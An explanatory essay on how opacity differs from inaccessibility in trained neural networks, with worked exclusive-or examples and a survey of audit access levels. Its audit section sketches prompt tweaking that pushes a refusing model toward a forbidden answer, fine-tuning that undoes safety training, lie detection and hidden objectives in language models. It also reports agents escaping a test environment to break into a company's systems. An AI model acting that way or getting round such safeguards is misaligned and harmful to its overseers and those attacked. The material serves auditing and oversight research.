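# Epistemic opacity in deep learning: how it differs from inaccessibility, and what the difference means for oversight

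## What a trained network is, and what there is to know about it

Deep learning is the method behind most present-day artificial intelligence (AI), including the chatbots that write text and computer code. It produces neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic governed by a large set of numbers. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, sets these numbers. It adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the ones its makers want. The finished network often works very well, but its makers often cannot explain how.

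A network is epistemically inaccessible to someone who cannot get the numbers inside it, for example because a company keeps them secret or the law forbids copying them. It is epistemically opaque if, even with all the numbers, that person would not know everything that matters about how they produce the output. The difference matters for oversight, the work of developers, auditors and regulators in checking, correcting or stopping an AI system, because a regulator can legally demand the numbers but cannot gain an understanding of them that way.

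### Weights, activations and layers

A network consists of units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called a bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function. For a unit with inputs x1 and x2, weights w1 and w2, and bias b:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

a = f(z)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. The function f can take several forms. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a widely used textbook, describes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as perhaps the most common. ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, though people often call both "weights".

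Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their activations are the inputs to the next layer. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The weights stay the same from one forward pass to the next, while the activations change with the input.

The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) explain in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on deep learning, that they have this name because the training data specify what the output layer should produce but not what the layers before it should do. Anyone who runs a network on their own computer can still print out a hidden layer's activations.

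### Two networks small enough to work by hand

The function "exclusive or" takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A plain weighted sum cannot compute it. To get 0 from (0, 0), the bias has to be 0. To get 1 from (1, 0) and from (0, 1), both weights have to be 1. But then (1, 1) gives 2 instead of 0. The weighted sum with the least squared error outputs 0.5 for every input. Stacking several weighted sums does not help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so a nonlinear function such as ReLU has to come between them.

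Network A is the solution that Goodfellow and colleagues give:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Network B does the same job with different weights:

g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = g1 + g2

Each has one hidden layer of two units. Take the input (1, 1). In Network A, h1 is ReLU(2), which is 2, and h2 is ReLU(1), which is 1, so y = 2 − 2·1 = 0. In Network B both differences are 0, and so is y. With the input (0, 1), Network A has h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, hence y = 1. Network B has g1 = ReLU(−1) = 0 and g2 = 1, hence y = 1 again. The full results for the four inputs are these:

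| x1, x2 | h1, h2 | Output of A | g1, g2 | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output on every row, but their hidden layers differ. In Network A, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same pair of activations, so the hidden layer doesn't preserve which input was the 1. Network B distinguishes those two cases but produces the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which Network A distinguishes. Roughly, Network A adds its inputs and Network B compares them.

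### How training sets the weights

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the weights of Network A by hand, and they point out that nobody could do this for a network with billions of weights. Training does it by trial and correction. It starts from small random weights and uses a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For exclusive or, the loss can be the average squared error over the four inputs:

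J = ¼ · Σ (target − y)²

Gradient descent then calculates, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, which an algorithm called backpropagation computes efficiently by working from the output back towards the input. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process.

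Adjusting one weight shows the mechanism. Suppose everything in Network A is right except the last weight, v, which multiplies h2 and starts at −1 instead of −2. Only the input (1, 1) makes h2 nonzero, so only that output is wrong. It is 2 + v = 1 when it should be 0. The loss is ¼(2 + v)², or 0.25, and its slope is ½(2 + v), or 0.5. Since the slope is positive, lowering v reduces the loss. With a step size of 1, the new v is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the loss drops to 0.0625. Each further step halves the remaining gap, so after ten steps v is about −1.999.

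Real training changes all the weights at once. Gradient descent would usually not find clean whole numbers like those of Network A, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge. Other weights solve the exclusive-or problem equally well, and the starting values determine which solution a run reaches. Network B also has a loss of zero on the four inputs, so a run could stop there.

### How a language model processes text

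A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all such models use an architecture called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in a later draft of their textbook. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer) that also reflects the token's position. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more. Each block has an attention layer, which brings into each token's list a weighted mixture of information from the tokens up to that point. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the list for "it" can draw on those for "chicken" and "road". Each block also has a feedforward layer, which processes every token's list separately. This layer has the same form as Network A (weights,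 then ReLU, then more weights) but is larger, with 2,048 hidden units in the original transformer compared with Network A's two. Both layers add their results to the token's list rather than replacing it, and this running total is called the "residual stream". After the last block, one more set of weights converts the final list into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

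The proportions in the attention mixture are often misleadingly called "attention weights". They are activations, because the model computes them afresh for every input.

Training such a model consists mostly of showing it text, having it predict each next token, and changing the weights so that the right token becomes more probable. Further stages train it to follow instructions, give the kind of answer people prefer, and reason through problems that have checkable solutions. According to the newest draft of Jurafsky and Martin (2026), Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens of text, and the largest models have many trillions of parameters.

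### The program people wrote and the network nobody wrote

People tend to call two different things "the AI's code": the program that trains the network and the weights that training produces.

The program that trains a network can be short. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) presents a single 200-line Python file that trains and runs a small language model without outside libraries. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of his post, the model has 4,192 parameters and learns from a list of 32,000 names. Its 27 tokens are the letters of the alphabet and a marker for where a name begins. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and it falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37 over 1,000 training steps of one name each. Guessing evenly among 27 tokens gives a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3, so the model does no better than chance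 at the start. A loss of 2.37 is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 11 tokens. Karpathy can explain every line of the program he wrote, but he did not choose the final value of any parameter.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, draw the same distinction in philosophical terms. They argue that the training procedure is transparent, since its rules are known and students in a first course often have to program backpropagation themselves. The trained network is opaque, even though its weights are open to inspection. A computation can be far too long to go through by hand without being opaque in this sense, as their comparison with Appel and Haken's 1977 computer proof of the four color theorem shows. The program checked 1,834 maps over more than a month, but Appel and Haken knew at each point what it was doing to a map, because it followed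 the method they would have used. A neural network trained to judge the same maps might get all of them right, but nobody could generally say how it evaluated any one of them.

Developers can have full access to a trained network and still not understand how it works. Anthropic holds all the weights of its model Claude, yet it writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies Claude learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the process to growing a plant. People choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but the exact structure that results is hard to predict or explain.

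The comparison is a fair description of how networks come about, but it is easy to infer too much from it. *Reading Made-Up Minds* likens a trained network to a compiled program, the file of raw machine instructions that a computer executes. A compiled program also looks like meaningless numbers, yet engineers have tools for recovering what it does. The network differs in having no original text written by a person, so nobody authored its weights. The essay rightly objects to concluding from this that nobody can understand them.

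Even the point about authorship is less secure than it was. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reports that Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab found that leading language models can interpret and modify another model's raw weights when given them as text. A model that can be pasted in as text is presumably small, so this is still far from writing a large network by hand.

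### Three questions about a network

We can ask what output any network gives, what procedure produces that output, and why training led to that procedure. People often answer one of these questions and believe they have answered another.

A network's outputs are the easiest thing to find out about it, at least for the inputs one has time to try, and observing them requires no access to its internals. The table above shows the outputs of Networks A and B for four inputs, and on that evidence the two networks are indistinguishable.

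The two networks use different procedures to produce their output, since one adds and the other compares. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the search for such procedures as an attempt to link particular components and patterns of activation to specific capacities, such as translating or doing arithmetic. This research field is called mechanistic interpretability, and its work starts from the weights. Written out in order, from the input weights to the output bias, Network A is the list 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0, and Network B is 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. A computer needs nothing else to run each network, but a person still has to work out that the first one adds and the second one compares, which takes a few minutes with nine numbers.

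Why training led to one procedure and not another is a question about the history of training. If gradient descent had arrived at Network A, the four training examples could not explain why it did not arrive at Network B, because both networks fit them perfectly. The explanation would have to involve the starting weights and the path training took from there. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described which mechanisms trained networks contain, and that much work remains on how and why they form.

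The remark that a chatbot "just predicts the next word" shows how these questions get confused. It correctly describes the form of the output and the goal of the first stage of training. It doesn't describe the procedure that produces the output, and it applies equally to Karpathy's model with 4,192 parameters and to one with trillions. An auditor who wants to know why a network came to work as it does may also need more than the weights, since a copy of them doesn't include the training data or the starting values. The auditor can therefore have the entire network and still lack access to the information needed to answer that question.

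## Deciding whether a system is inaccessible or opaque

An auditor who has a network's weights but not its training data is missing a record, while one who has both and still cannot say how the network works is missing an explanation. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), an early textbook on control in machines and living things by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, describes a simple case of a missing record. An engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals. The engineer may apply any voltages or shocks to the inputs, and must work out as much as possible about the contents by watching the outputs, without opening the box. The term "black box", which people now apply to AI systems, comes from engineering problems of this kind.

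Some facts about a sealed box stay hidden however long the engineer tests it. Suppose the box contains Network A from the exclusive-or example, in which h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. Now double the weights and the bias that lead into the second hidden unit, and halve the weight that leads out of it:

k2 = ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2)

y = h1 − k2

Since ReLU(2z) equals 2·ReLU(z), the altered network gives the same output as Network A for every input, not only for 0s and 1s. But for the input (1, 1), its second hidden unit has an activation of 2 instead of 1. The engineer could never tell from the terminals which version the box contains, but would know on opening it.

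Anyone with a trained network on their own disk already has access to its internals. *Neural Networks and Explanatory Opacity*, a recorded talk from the British research network AI3SD, describes why the remaining opacity is puzzling. People in neuroscience often take an explanation to be the mechanisms behind what they observe, and the designers of a deep network already have complete access to its mechanisms.

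### Opacity to whom, and when

Philosophers took up the problem of systems that people can inspect but not understand through computer simulations, which calculate how a system such as the climate develops over time. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the definitions that later writers cite most. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

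If E is the set of relevant elements and K(X, t) is the set of elements that X knows at time t, the definitions become:

Opaque to X at t: K(X, t) does not contain all of E.

Essentially opaque to X: K(X, t) could never contain all of E, given the kind of agent X is.

A system is opaque to a person if there is even one element of it they don't know. It can be essentially opaque even if every element is knowable on its own. For example, a person might be able to check any one of a billion multiplications but not all of them.

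Both definitions depend on the agent. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader counts a step as a relevant part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to include. Ordinary opacity also depends on time, so a process can stop being opaque to someone who studies it for a week. The definition of essential opacity doesn't mention time, but Humphreys expects that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require a computer, the opacity of the step from model to application would disappear. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, therefore takes "essential" to mean that an agent has no realistic way past its real-world limits. Better tools can change what is realistic, so an essentially opaque process may not stay opaque.

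The agent can be an AI system as well as a person. According to Greif, Humphreys considered forms of science that AI systems could follow and humans could not. An AI system may also be unable to follow something that humans can. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026), which applies "Humphreys opacity" to current language models, suggests that a running copy of a model such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 lacks insight into its own workings. Asking a chatbot how it reached an answer therefore cannot replace examining its internals.

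Humphreys's definition covers every reason for not knowing, so Ashby's sealed box counts as opaque to the engineer, as does a program that nobody has bothered to read. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that ignorance alone is not opacity, because something must make knowing difficult. He defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise, even when they know the model and how the program implements it. His definition therefore applies once the box is open, which makes it a better guide to the problem that trained networks pose.

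Beisbart also objects to the phrase "epistemically relevant elements", and Network A illustrates the problem. If it is divided into large parts, it has only two, one that adds the inputs and one that corrects the sum when both inputs are 1. Anyone can know both parts, so nothing is opaque. If a network of realistic size is divided into single multiplications, it has far too many elements to know, but it is doubtful that all of them are relevant. To repair the definition, Durán and Formanek treat a simulation as an argument from its assumptions to its outcome, and call it opaque if nobody can check all the steps by hand. Beisbart replies that this describes only the well-known problem of verifying that a program has solved its equations correctly. A user can be confident that it has and still not understand why it produced that outcome.

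### Secrecy and other failures of access

Inaccessibility has no settled definition, and the word causes confusion. Humphreys writes that automation made the details of some computations "completely inaccessible to humans", although the people who ran them could have printed out any step. It is more useful to call a system epistemically inaccessible to an agent at a time if the agent cannot then obtain the internal states that bear on the agent's question. The obstacle may be physical, as when no instrument can make the measurement, or it may be legal or commercial.

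The closest term in the literature comes from Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine learning. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, list her three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at the scale of application. Secrecy is a common cause of inaccessibility, but a living brain is inaccessible without anyone keeping it secret. Technical illiteracy is a different problem, since someone who cannot read code may have all of it and can hire a person who reads code. Only the difficulty that comes with scale remains for an expert with full access.

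Facchini and Termine's term "access opacity" covers much more than inaccessibility. They take epistemic access to an element to mean figuring out where it is and what role it plays in the system. A designer who withholds details can prevent this, and so can a user's lack of background knowledge or the system's size and complexity. An engineer who has downloaded all of a model's weights may therefore still face access opacity. When auditors report a "lack of access", it's worth checking whether they never received the files or received them but could not interpret them.

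Facchini and Termine's analysis is also useful because it treats the training data, the training procedure and the trained model separately. A developer can publish the weights while keeping the data secret. Data can also be lost without any secrecy, as when a system learns in an open environment such as the web, where they consider it practically impossible to determine afterwards which data influenced it. Even an auditor who has the training set may find it unreadable, because developers often convert raw data into a numerical format and cannot convert it back.

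They distinguish access opacity from link opacity and semantic opacity. Link opacity concerns the relation between a model and the part of the world it is meant to represent. For example, a molecular biologist may want to know how mutations produce a disease. A decision tree, a set of if-then rules that anyone can read, may predict the disease from the genome as well as a deep network does. Both have link opacity for the biologist because neither shows the biological mechanism. Semantic opacity concerns the meaning of what a system stores. The symbols in a rule-based system stand for definite things, such as a symptom or a drug. The weights in a deep network are set during training to reduce error, and they have no standard interpretation.

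Giving someone a full copy of a model removes only the access opacity that comes from withholding it. The biologist with a readable decision tree already has a full copy, but having it doesn't help answer the question about mutations.

### What can remain unclear with every number in hand

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel examines the opacity that troubles skilled people who build and use a system, setting aside secrecy and users' lack of skill. She divides transparency, the opposite of opacity, into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and input data.

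Her examples show that each kind can be missing separately:

- Climate models accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the program work for no theoretical reason. The model may look as if it follows a tidy algorithm when the fixes have changed what it actually does, so functional transparency suffers.
- Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project in cosmology, ran the same model in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. The results disagreed, and the comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. They had known which algorithm they wanted, but not everything about how the code realized it.
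- Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes that balloons carry to high altitude. A perfect understanding of the algorithm and the code would not reveal this, because the fault exists only in a particular run on a particular machine.

Functional transparency is usually what people lack in a trained network. Creel points out that someone with the weights and an input image can trace the responses of thousands of units and predict how the network will classify the image. They still would not know why the network classified it successfully or how much each unit contributed. Creel's division lets an overseer ask for less than complete understanding. For example, someone looking for a hardware fault needs run transparency but does not need a theory of how the network recognizes images.

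Opacity can also concern either a network's behavior or its training. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its parameters. Someone who has worked out that Network B compares its two inputs can explain every output, so Network B is not inference-opaque to that person, who still may not know why training ended at Network B instead of Network A. A spam filter that stores a frequency for each of a million words is inference-opaque but not training-opaque. Anyone can recompute a given frequency from the training messages, but nobody can keep a million of them in mind to see why the filter rejected a message.

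The philosopher Florian Boge draws a related distinction between how-opacity and what-opacity. How-opacity concerns the way a network changes in response to data, though Greif describes it more broadly as a lack of insight into how a model operates. What-opacity concerns what the network has learned from the data. For example, researchers training a network to find tumors in X-ray images might follow how its layers change throughout training without discovering whether it relies on the tumor or on a hospital's label in the corner of the image. They might also find that covering the label ruins the network's accuracy, and so learn what it relies on without knowing how its layers developed. Boge considers what-opacity specific to machine learning. People who build a simulation begin with assumptions about what they are simulating, whereas a network can pick up features of the data that nobody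 had thought of.

Greif offers a reason why inspecting a computer model's elements so often fails to reveal what they represent. The same few operations can model almost anything. Additions and ReLUs can compute exclusive-or, classify images or produce text, and one cannot tell from a single addition which of these tasks it belongs to. Different sets of elements can also do the same job, as Network A and its altered version do. Scientists, by contrast, choose the parts of a traditional scientific model for their resemblance to parts of the real thing.

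These vocabularies only partly overlap, and philosophers are still working on them, including Raleigh and Knoks (2025) in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*. An overseer does not have to choose one, and only needs to state which fact is missing and then find out whether the records that would contain it are missing too.

### Would slowing a computation down make it transparent?

If opacity came only from the speed of computers, slowing them down would remove it. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys imagined slowing a computation until a human could, in principle, examine each step, and wrote that the process would then become transparent. Creel quotes the passage and disagrees with it on two grounds.

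Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but a programmer can read the log afterwards, so speed is not the obstacle. The Crooked Timber post makes the corresponding distinction for language models. Neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and it isn't obvious that they always could afterwards. For Creel, the obstacle is length, because checking every step of a large program by hand could take longer than a human lifetime.

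A rough calculation supports her. To produce one token, Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, multiplies nearly every parameter by an activation. A person doing one multiplication per second without stopping would need about 12,800 years to do this, but only about an hour for Karpathy's model, which has 4,192 parameters.

The disagreement on this point is smaller than it looks, because by 2009 Humphreys himself was insisting that philosophers of science attend to what people can do in practice. He called it a "philosophical fantasy" to reason from an imaginary computer that calculates every state instantly, and he rejected the similar suggestion that everything in a simulation could in principle be worked out without computers. Creel treats his earlier and later definitions as equivalent, but the later paper gives little support for calling a network transparent because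 someone with unlimited time could check it.

Her other objection, that tracing steps does not show how they combine, would still hold if the clerk had unlimited time. After an hour with Karpathy's model, a person has the probability of each possible next letter and a list of several thousand products. Even if all of the arithmetic is right, the person still may not know which products mattered, or what the model would do with a different name.

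Creel makes the same criticism of a stricter proposal by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who calls a model "simulatable" if a human can step through every calculation for a prediction in a reasonable time. She replies that one easy path proves little about a whole program, since that path might immediately produce an error message. No one could follow every path, because the number of possible inputs is infinite. A person needs to know how the parts relate, because the program's behavior on new inputs follows from those relations.

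Humphreys gives an example that arguably counts against his own earlier position. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody reading it would recognize turbulence or temperature in it, even if it were printed more slowly.

In Beisbart's thought experiment, a super-scientist named Susan knows all the relevant details of the computations in a simulation and has checked every one. She may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and that one step earlier it exceeded 0.8 and two others each exceeded 0.1, without grasping that the earlier values are the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone differently. Understanding requires both abilities, so the simulation can remain opaque to her.

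Beisbart argues that Susan often can't just change something and run the program again, because this would take too much computing time. His example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office that predicted a sea level rise of 0.44 meters from 1990 to 2100. On one older processor, a low-resolution version needed about four hours to simulate a month. At that rate, answering a single what-if question about the whole period would take about 220 days.

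Beisbart's answer is much weaker for neural networks. One forward pass through a large model takes a fraction of a second on suitable hardware, so an investigator can test thousands of what-if questions in an afternoon. That makes networks easier to investigate than climate models in one important respect. But the investigator still has to find a pattern that extends to cases nobody has run, and he notes that repeated runs often support only rough conclusions, such as that rainfall increases when some parameter does.

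It also matters who counts as the agent. If X is a human with a computer, the clerk's 12,800 years shrink to almost nothing, because the computer can check the arithmetic. Beisbart leaves open what opacity means for such a partnership. The computer removes the problem of length, but a log of correct multiplications still doesn't explain how they combine. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, similarly criticize research that divides a trained system into pieces and explains them one at a time. They argue that it fails to show how the system works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding this.

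### A test with an imaginary copy

The quickest way to tell inaccessibility from opacity is to ask whether a full copy of the system's internal state would let the investigator answer the question. If it would, but the investigator cannot get a copy, the system is inaccessible. If the investigator has a copy and still cannot answer the question, the system is opaque. If the investigator has no copy and one would not be enough, the system is both inaccessible and opaque.

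The test works only for a specific question and a specific investigator, with given skills and a given amount of time. "How does this model work?" is too vague, because having a copy of the model would be enough to answer some versions of the question but not others. The table applies the test to six systems.

| System | Question | Can the investigator get a full copy? | Would a copy answer the question? | Barrier |
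|---|---|---|---|---|
| A living human brain | How does it recognize a face? | No, because no instrument records every cell and connection | No | Both |
| A sealed electrical device | Which input is wired to which output? | Not without breaking the seal | Yes | Inaccessibility |
| A chatbot behind an online interface | How does it decide which requests to refuse? | Not unless the company agrees or the law compels it | No | Both |
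| Encrypted weights on the auditor's disk | Are they the same weights that the company published? | Not without the key | Yes | Inaccessibility |
| A downloadable language model | By what procedure does it translate a sentence? | Yes | No | Opacity |
| A large climate simulation, for its own developers | Why did it predict a rise of 0.44 meters and not 0.32? | Yes | No | Opacity |

Whether a system is inaccessible or opaque can depend on the question being asked. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company has replaced the model behind its chatbot since last month. With copies from both dates, a computer could answer this in minutes by comparing two lists of numbers, so for that question the chatbot is inaccessible but not opaque. Similarly, a downloadable model is not opaque to someone who only wants to know how many layers it has.

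Encrypted weights are the row most likely to mislead. The auditor has the whole file, and it looks as meaningless as an ordinary weight file. However, somebody has a short key that turns the encrypted file back into weights, while nobody has a comparable key that turns weights into an explanation. Decrypting the file therefore removes the inaccessibility completely but may do nothing to reduce the opacity.

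An outside auditor can usually get some idea of what a copy of the model would reveal by asking people who already have one. The company behind the chatbot can read all of its weights, so the auditor can ask whether the company's engineers know how the model decides which requests to refuse. If they can show this convincingly, the auditor's problem is access. If they can't, a copy alone is unlikely to help, though an auditor with better methods might still succeed. If the company won't say, the auditor can instead find out what specialists have learned about a similar model with published weights.

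What a "full copy" must include depends on the question. For a question about one output, it means the weights, the program that runs them, the input and the activations. For a question about why training produced this network, it also means the training data, their order and the starting weights. Leaving any of these out makes a missing record look like opacity. Creel discusses the scores that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The scores often rely on the number of previous arrests, and the likelihood of arrest for the same offense differs by race. A defendant could read the algorithm and every line of the code without discovering the resulting bias, because the evidence lies in how the data were collected. Finding it requires a record of that collection, which a better explanation of the code would not replace.

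A "no" in the fourth column is also provisional. It means that this investigator could not answer the question from a copy of the system in the time available. A better-equipped team, or the same investigator a year later, might be able to answer it.

### Systems with both barriers

Most leading AI models are both inaccessible and opaque to outsiders, and each problem can hide the other. While a model is closed, outsiders can't find out how opaque it is. The company can then argue that disclosure would be pointless because no one could understand the weights. That argument fails for any question that outsiders could answer with a copy of the weights, such as whether the model has changed. The opposite mistake is to call a model transparent because its weights are public, which shows only that outsiders can access the weights.

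A system can be both inaccessible and opaque without anyone keeping secrets. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, register about 600 million collisions a second, and the sorting procedure discards all but about 100 of them. Creel reports that a group of physicists there was considering deep learning for this job, and that some of their colleagues called the prospect "a nightmare". The physicists would have the sorting network's weights but could not reconstruct why it judged one collision interesting and another not. They also could not examine the collisions it rejected, because that data would be gone. Better methods of interpretation might one day explain the network's judgments, but they could not recover the data. The only remedy is to decide beforehand to keep a sample of what the network rejects.

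Old software can be inaccessible in one respect and opaque in another. The developers of a climate model may have all of its code, including a fix that someone added years ago to stop the program from failing. If that person left no note, the developers have no record of the reason for the fix. They can still start studying how it interacts with everything others have added since, because they already have the code.

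The order in which an investigator meets the barriers depends on the system. With a chatbot behind an interface, access comes first, because most methods for studying a network's internals need its weights or activations. Facchini and Termine observe that limited access to a trained model can cause semantic and link opacity, since people cannot interpret parts they have never examined. With a brain, scientists work on both barriers together, and a new recording technique may be of little use until they have a theory of what to look for. An auditor with a downloadable model already has the weights and can start on the opacity, but may later find that one of the questions requires access to the training data.

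## Getting access to the inside of a model

An auditor who cannot get a full copy of a model can often get partial access. The levels of access, from lowest to highest, are the text a model produces, the probabilities behind that text, the gradients and activations of a run, the weights, and the data and records from training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains which auditing techniques need which kind of access. It uses "black-box access" for sending inputs and seeing outputs, and "white-box access" for reading and changing weights and activations. "Grey-box access" can mean almost anything in between, so an auditor whose contract promises it should ask which numbers it includes.

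### What each level makes possible

An auditor who sees only a model's text outputs can run sets of test questions, try to talk the model past its safeguards, and count how often it fails. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee there are no other failures. For example, a tester limited to the four inputs made of 0s and 1s cannot tell Networks A and B, the two small exclusive-or networks, apart, however often the test is repeated. The input (0.5, 0.5) would distinguish them, since Network A gives 1 and Network B gives 0. Nobody can try every input to a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different prompts of ten tokens each.

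An auditor can answer some questions from a model's outputs alone. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and had an automated auditor estimate the gap between each one's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the hidden layers reduced the auditor's error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while sending more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own network was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit because the results show how the system would actually behave and the risks are smaller than with deeper access.

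Output probabilities show how likely a model was to give answers it didn't give. If a forbidden answer has a probability of one in a thousand, an auditor who sees only text needs about a thousand samples on average to see it once, while one who sees probabilities can find it in a single run. The auditor can also use probabilities to develop an attack, changing a prompt a little at a time and keeping each change that makes the forbidden answer more likely, even while the model still refuses.

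Activations distinguish Network A from Network B without any new inputs, because their hidden layers differ. This level of access also provides gradients, which here measure how fast the output changes with each number in the input. An attacker can use them to work out how to alter the whole input at once. A 224-by-224-pixel image in three colors contains about 150,000 numbers. Testing them one at a time takes about as many queries, but backpropagation computes every rate of change in one pass.

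Access to activations can also provide evidence that a model lacks some ability. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot flatters its users' politics. The auditor may find flattery in conversations, but finding none would not rule it out. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model would have no basis for that flattery. Testing classifiers therefore gives better evidence than conversations do, though an auditor can only report that the classifiers they tried did not work.

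In two further experiments, Goyal and colleagues measured what activations add. They scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

- In the first, a dishonest developer answered some queries with a classifier's response to a different input. A detector that saw only the final yes-or-no prediction scored 0.5, however much data it had. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05.
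- In the second, detectors looked for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper one 0.01 or less. A detector with that layer and 100 example conversations scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on some kinds of lies the detectors did worse with more access. So an auditor with access to a model's activations still has to show that a detector works on the kind of lie at issue.

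An auditor with the weights can find out things that activations on a fixed set of inputs cannot reveal. Suppose someone replaces the second hidden unit of Network A with ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 3). On the four permitted inputs, the unit's activations are still 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the network's outputs are also unchanged. Anyone who reads the weights will notice the change, and can work out that for (1, 0.5) the original network gives 0.5 and the altered one gives 1.5.

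An auditor who has a model's weights can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Fine-tuning therefore lets an auditor look for abilities that a model's training has hidden and estimate what a thief could do with the model.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to training data and records, which show where a model came from. Researchers examining widely used training sets have found hateful content and material showing child abuse that earlier checks had missed. Records can also show whose judgments were used to train the model and which problems its developer already knew about. In an auditing experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, the team that uncovered a model's hidden objective had the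 training data as well as the weights.

Records matter even more when something goes wrong before release. In the summer of 2026, agents built on OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

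### Why companies withhold access

For most leading models, the company that trained the model decides who sees inside it. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a company's own teams may have full access while outside researchers often work with a black box, and competition is making companies more restrictive. Companies give several reasons for restricting access, some stronger than others.

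Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that even output probabilities can leak trade secrets, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture. The last step of a language model turns a list of activations, say 4,096 of them, into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. However many inputs someone tries, the scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways, so with enough scores they can use linear algebra to recover the length of the list.

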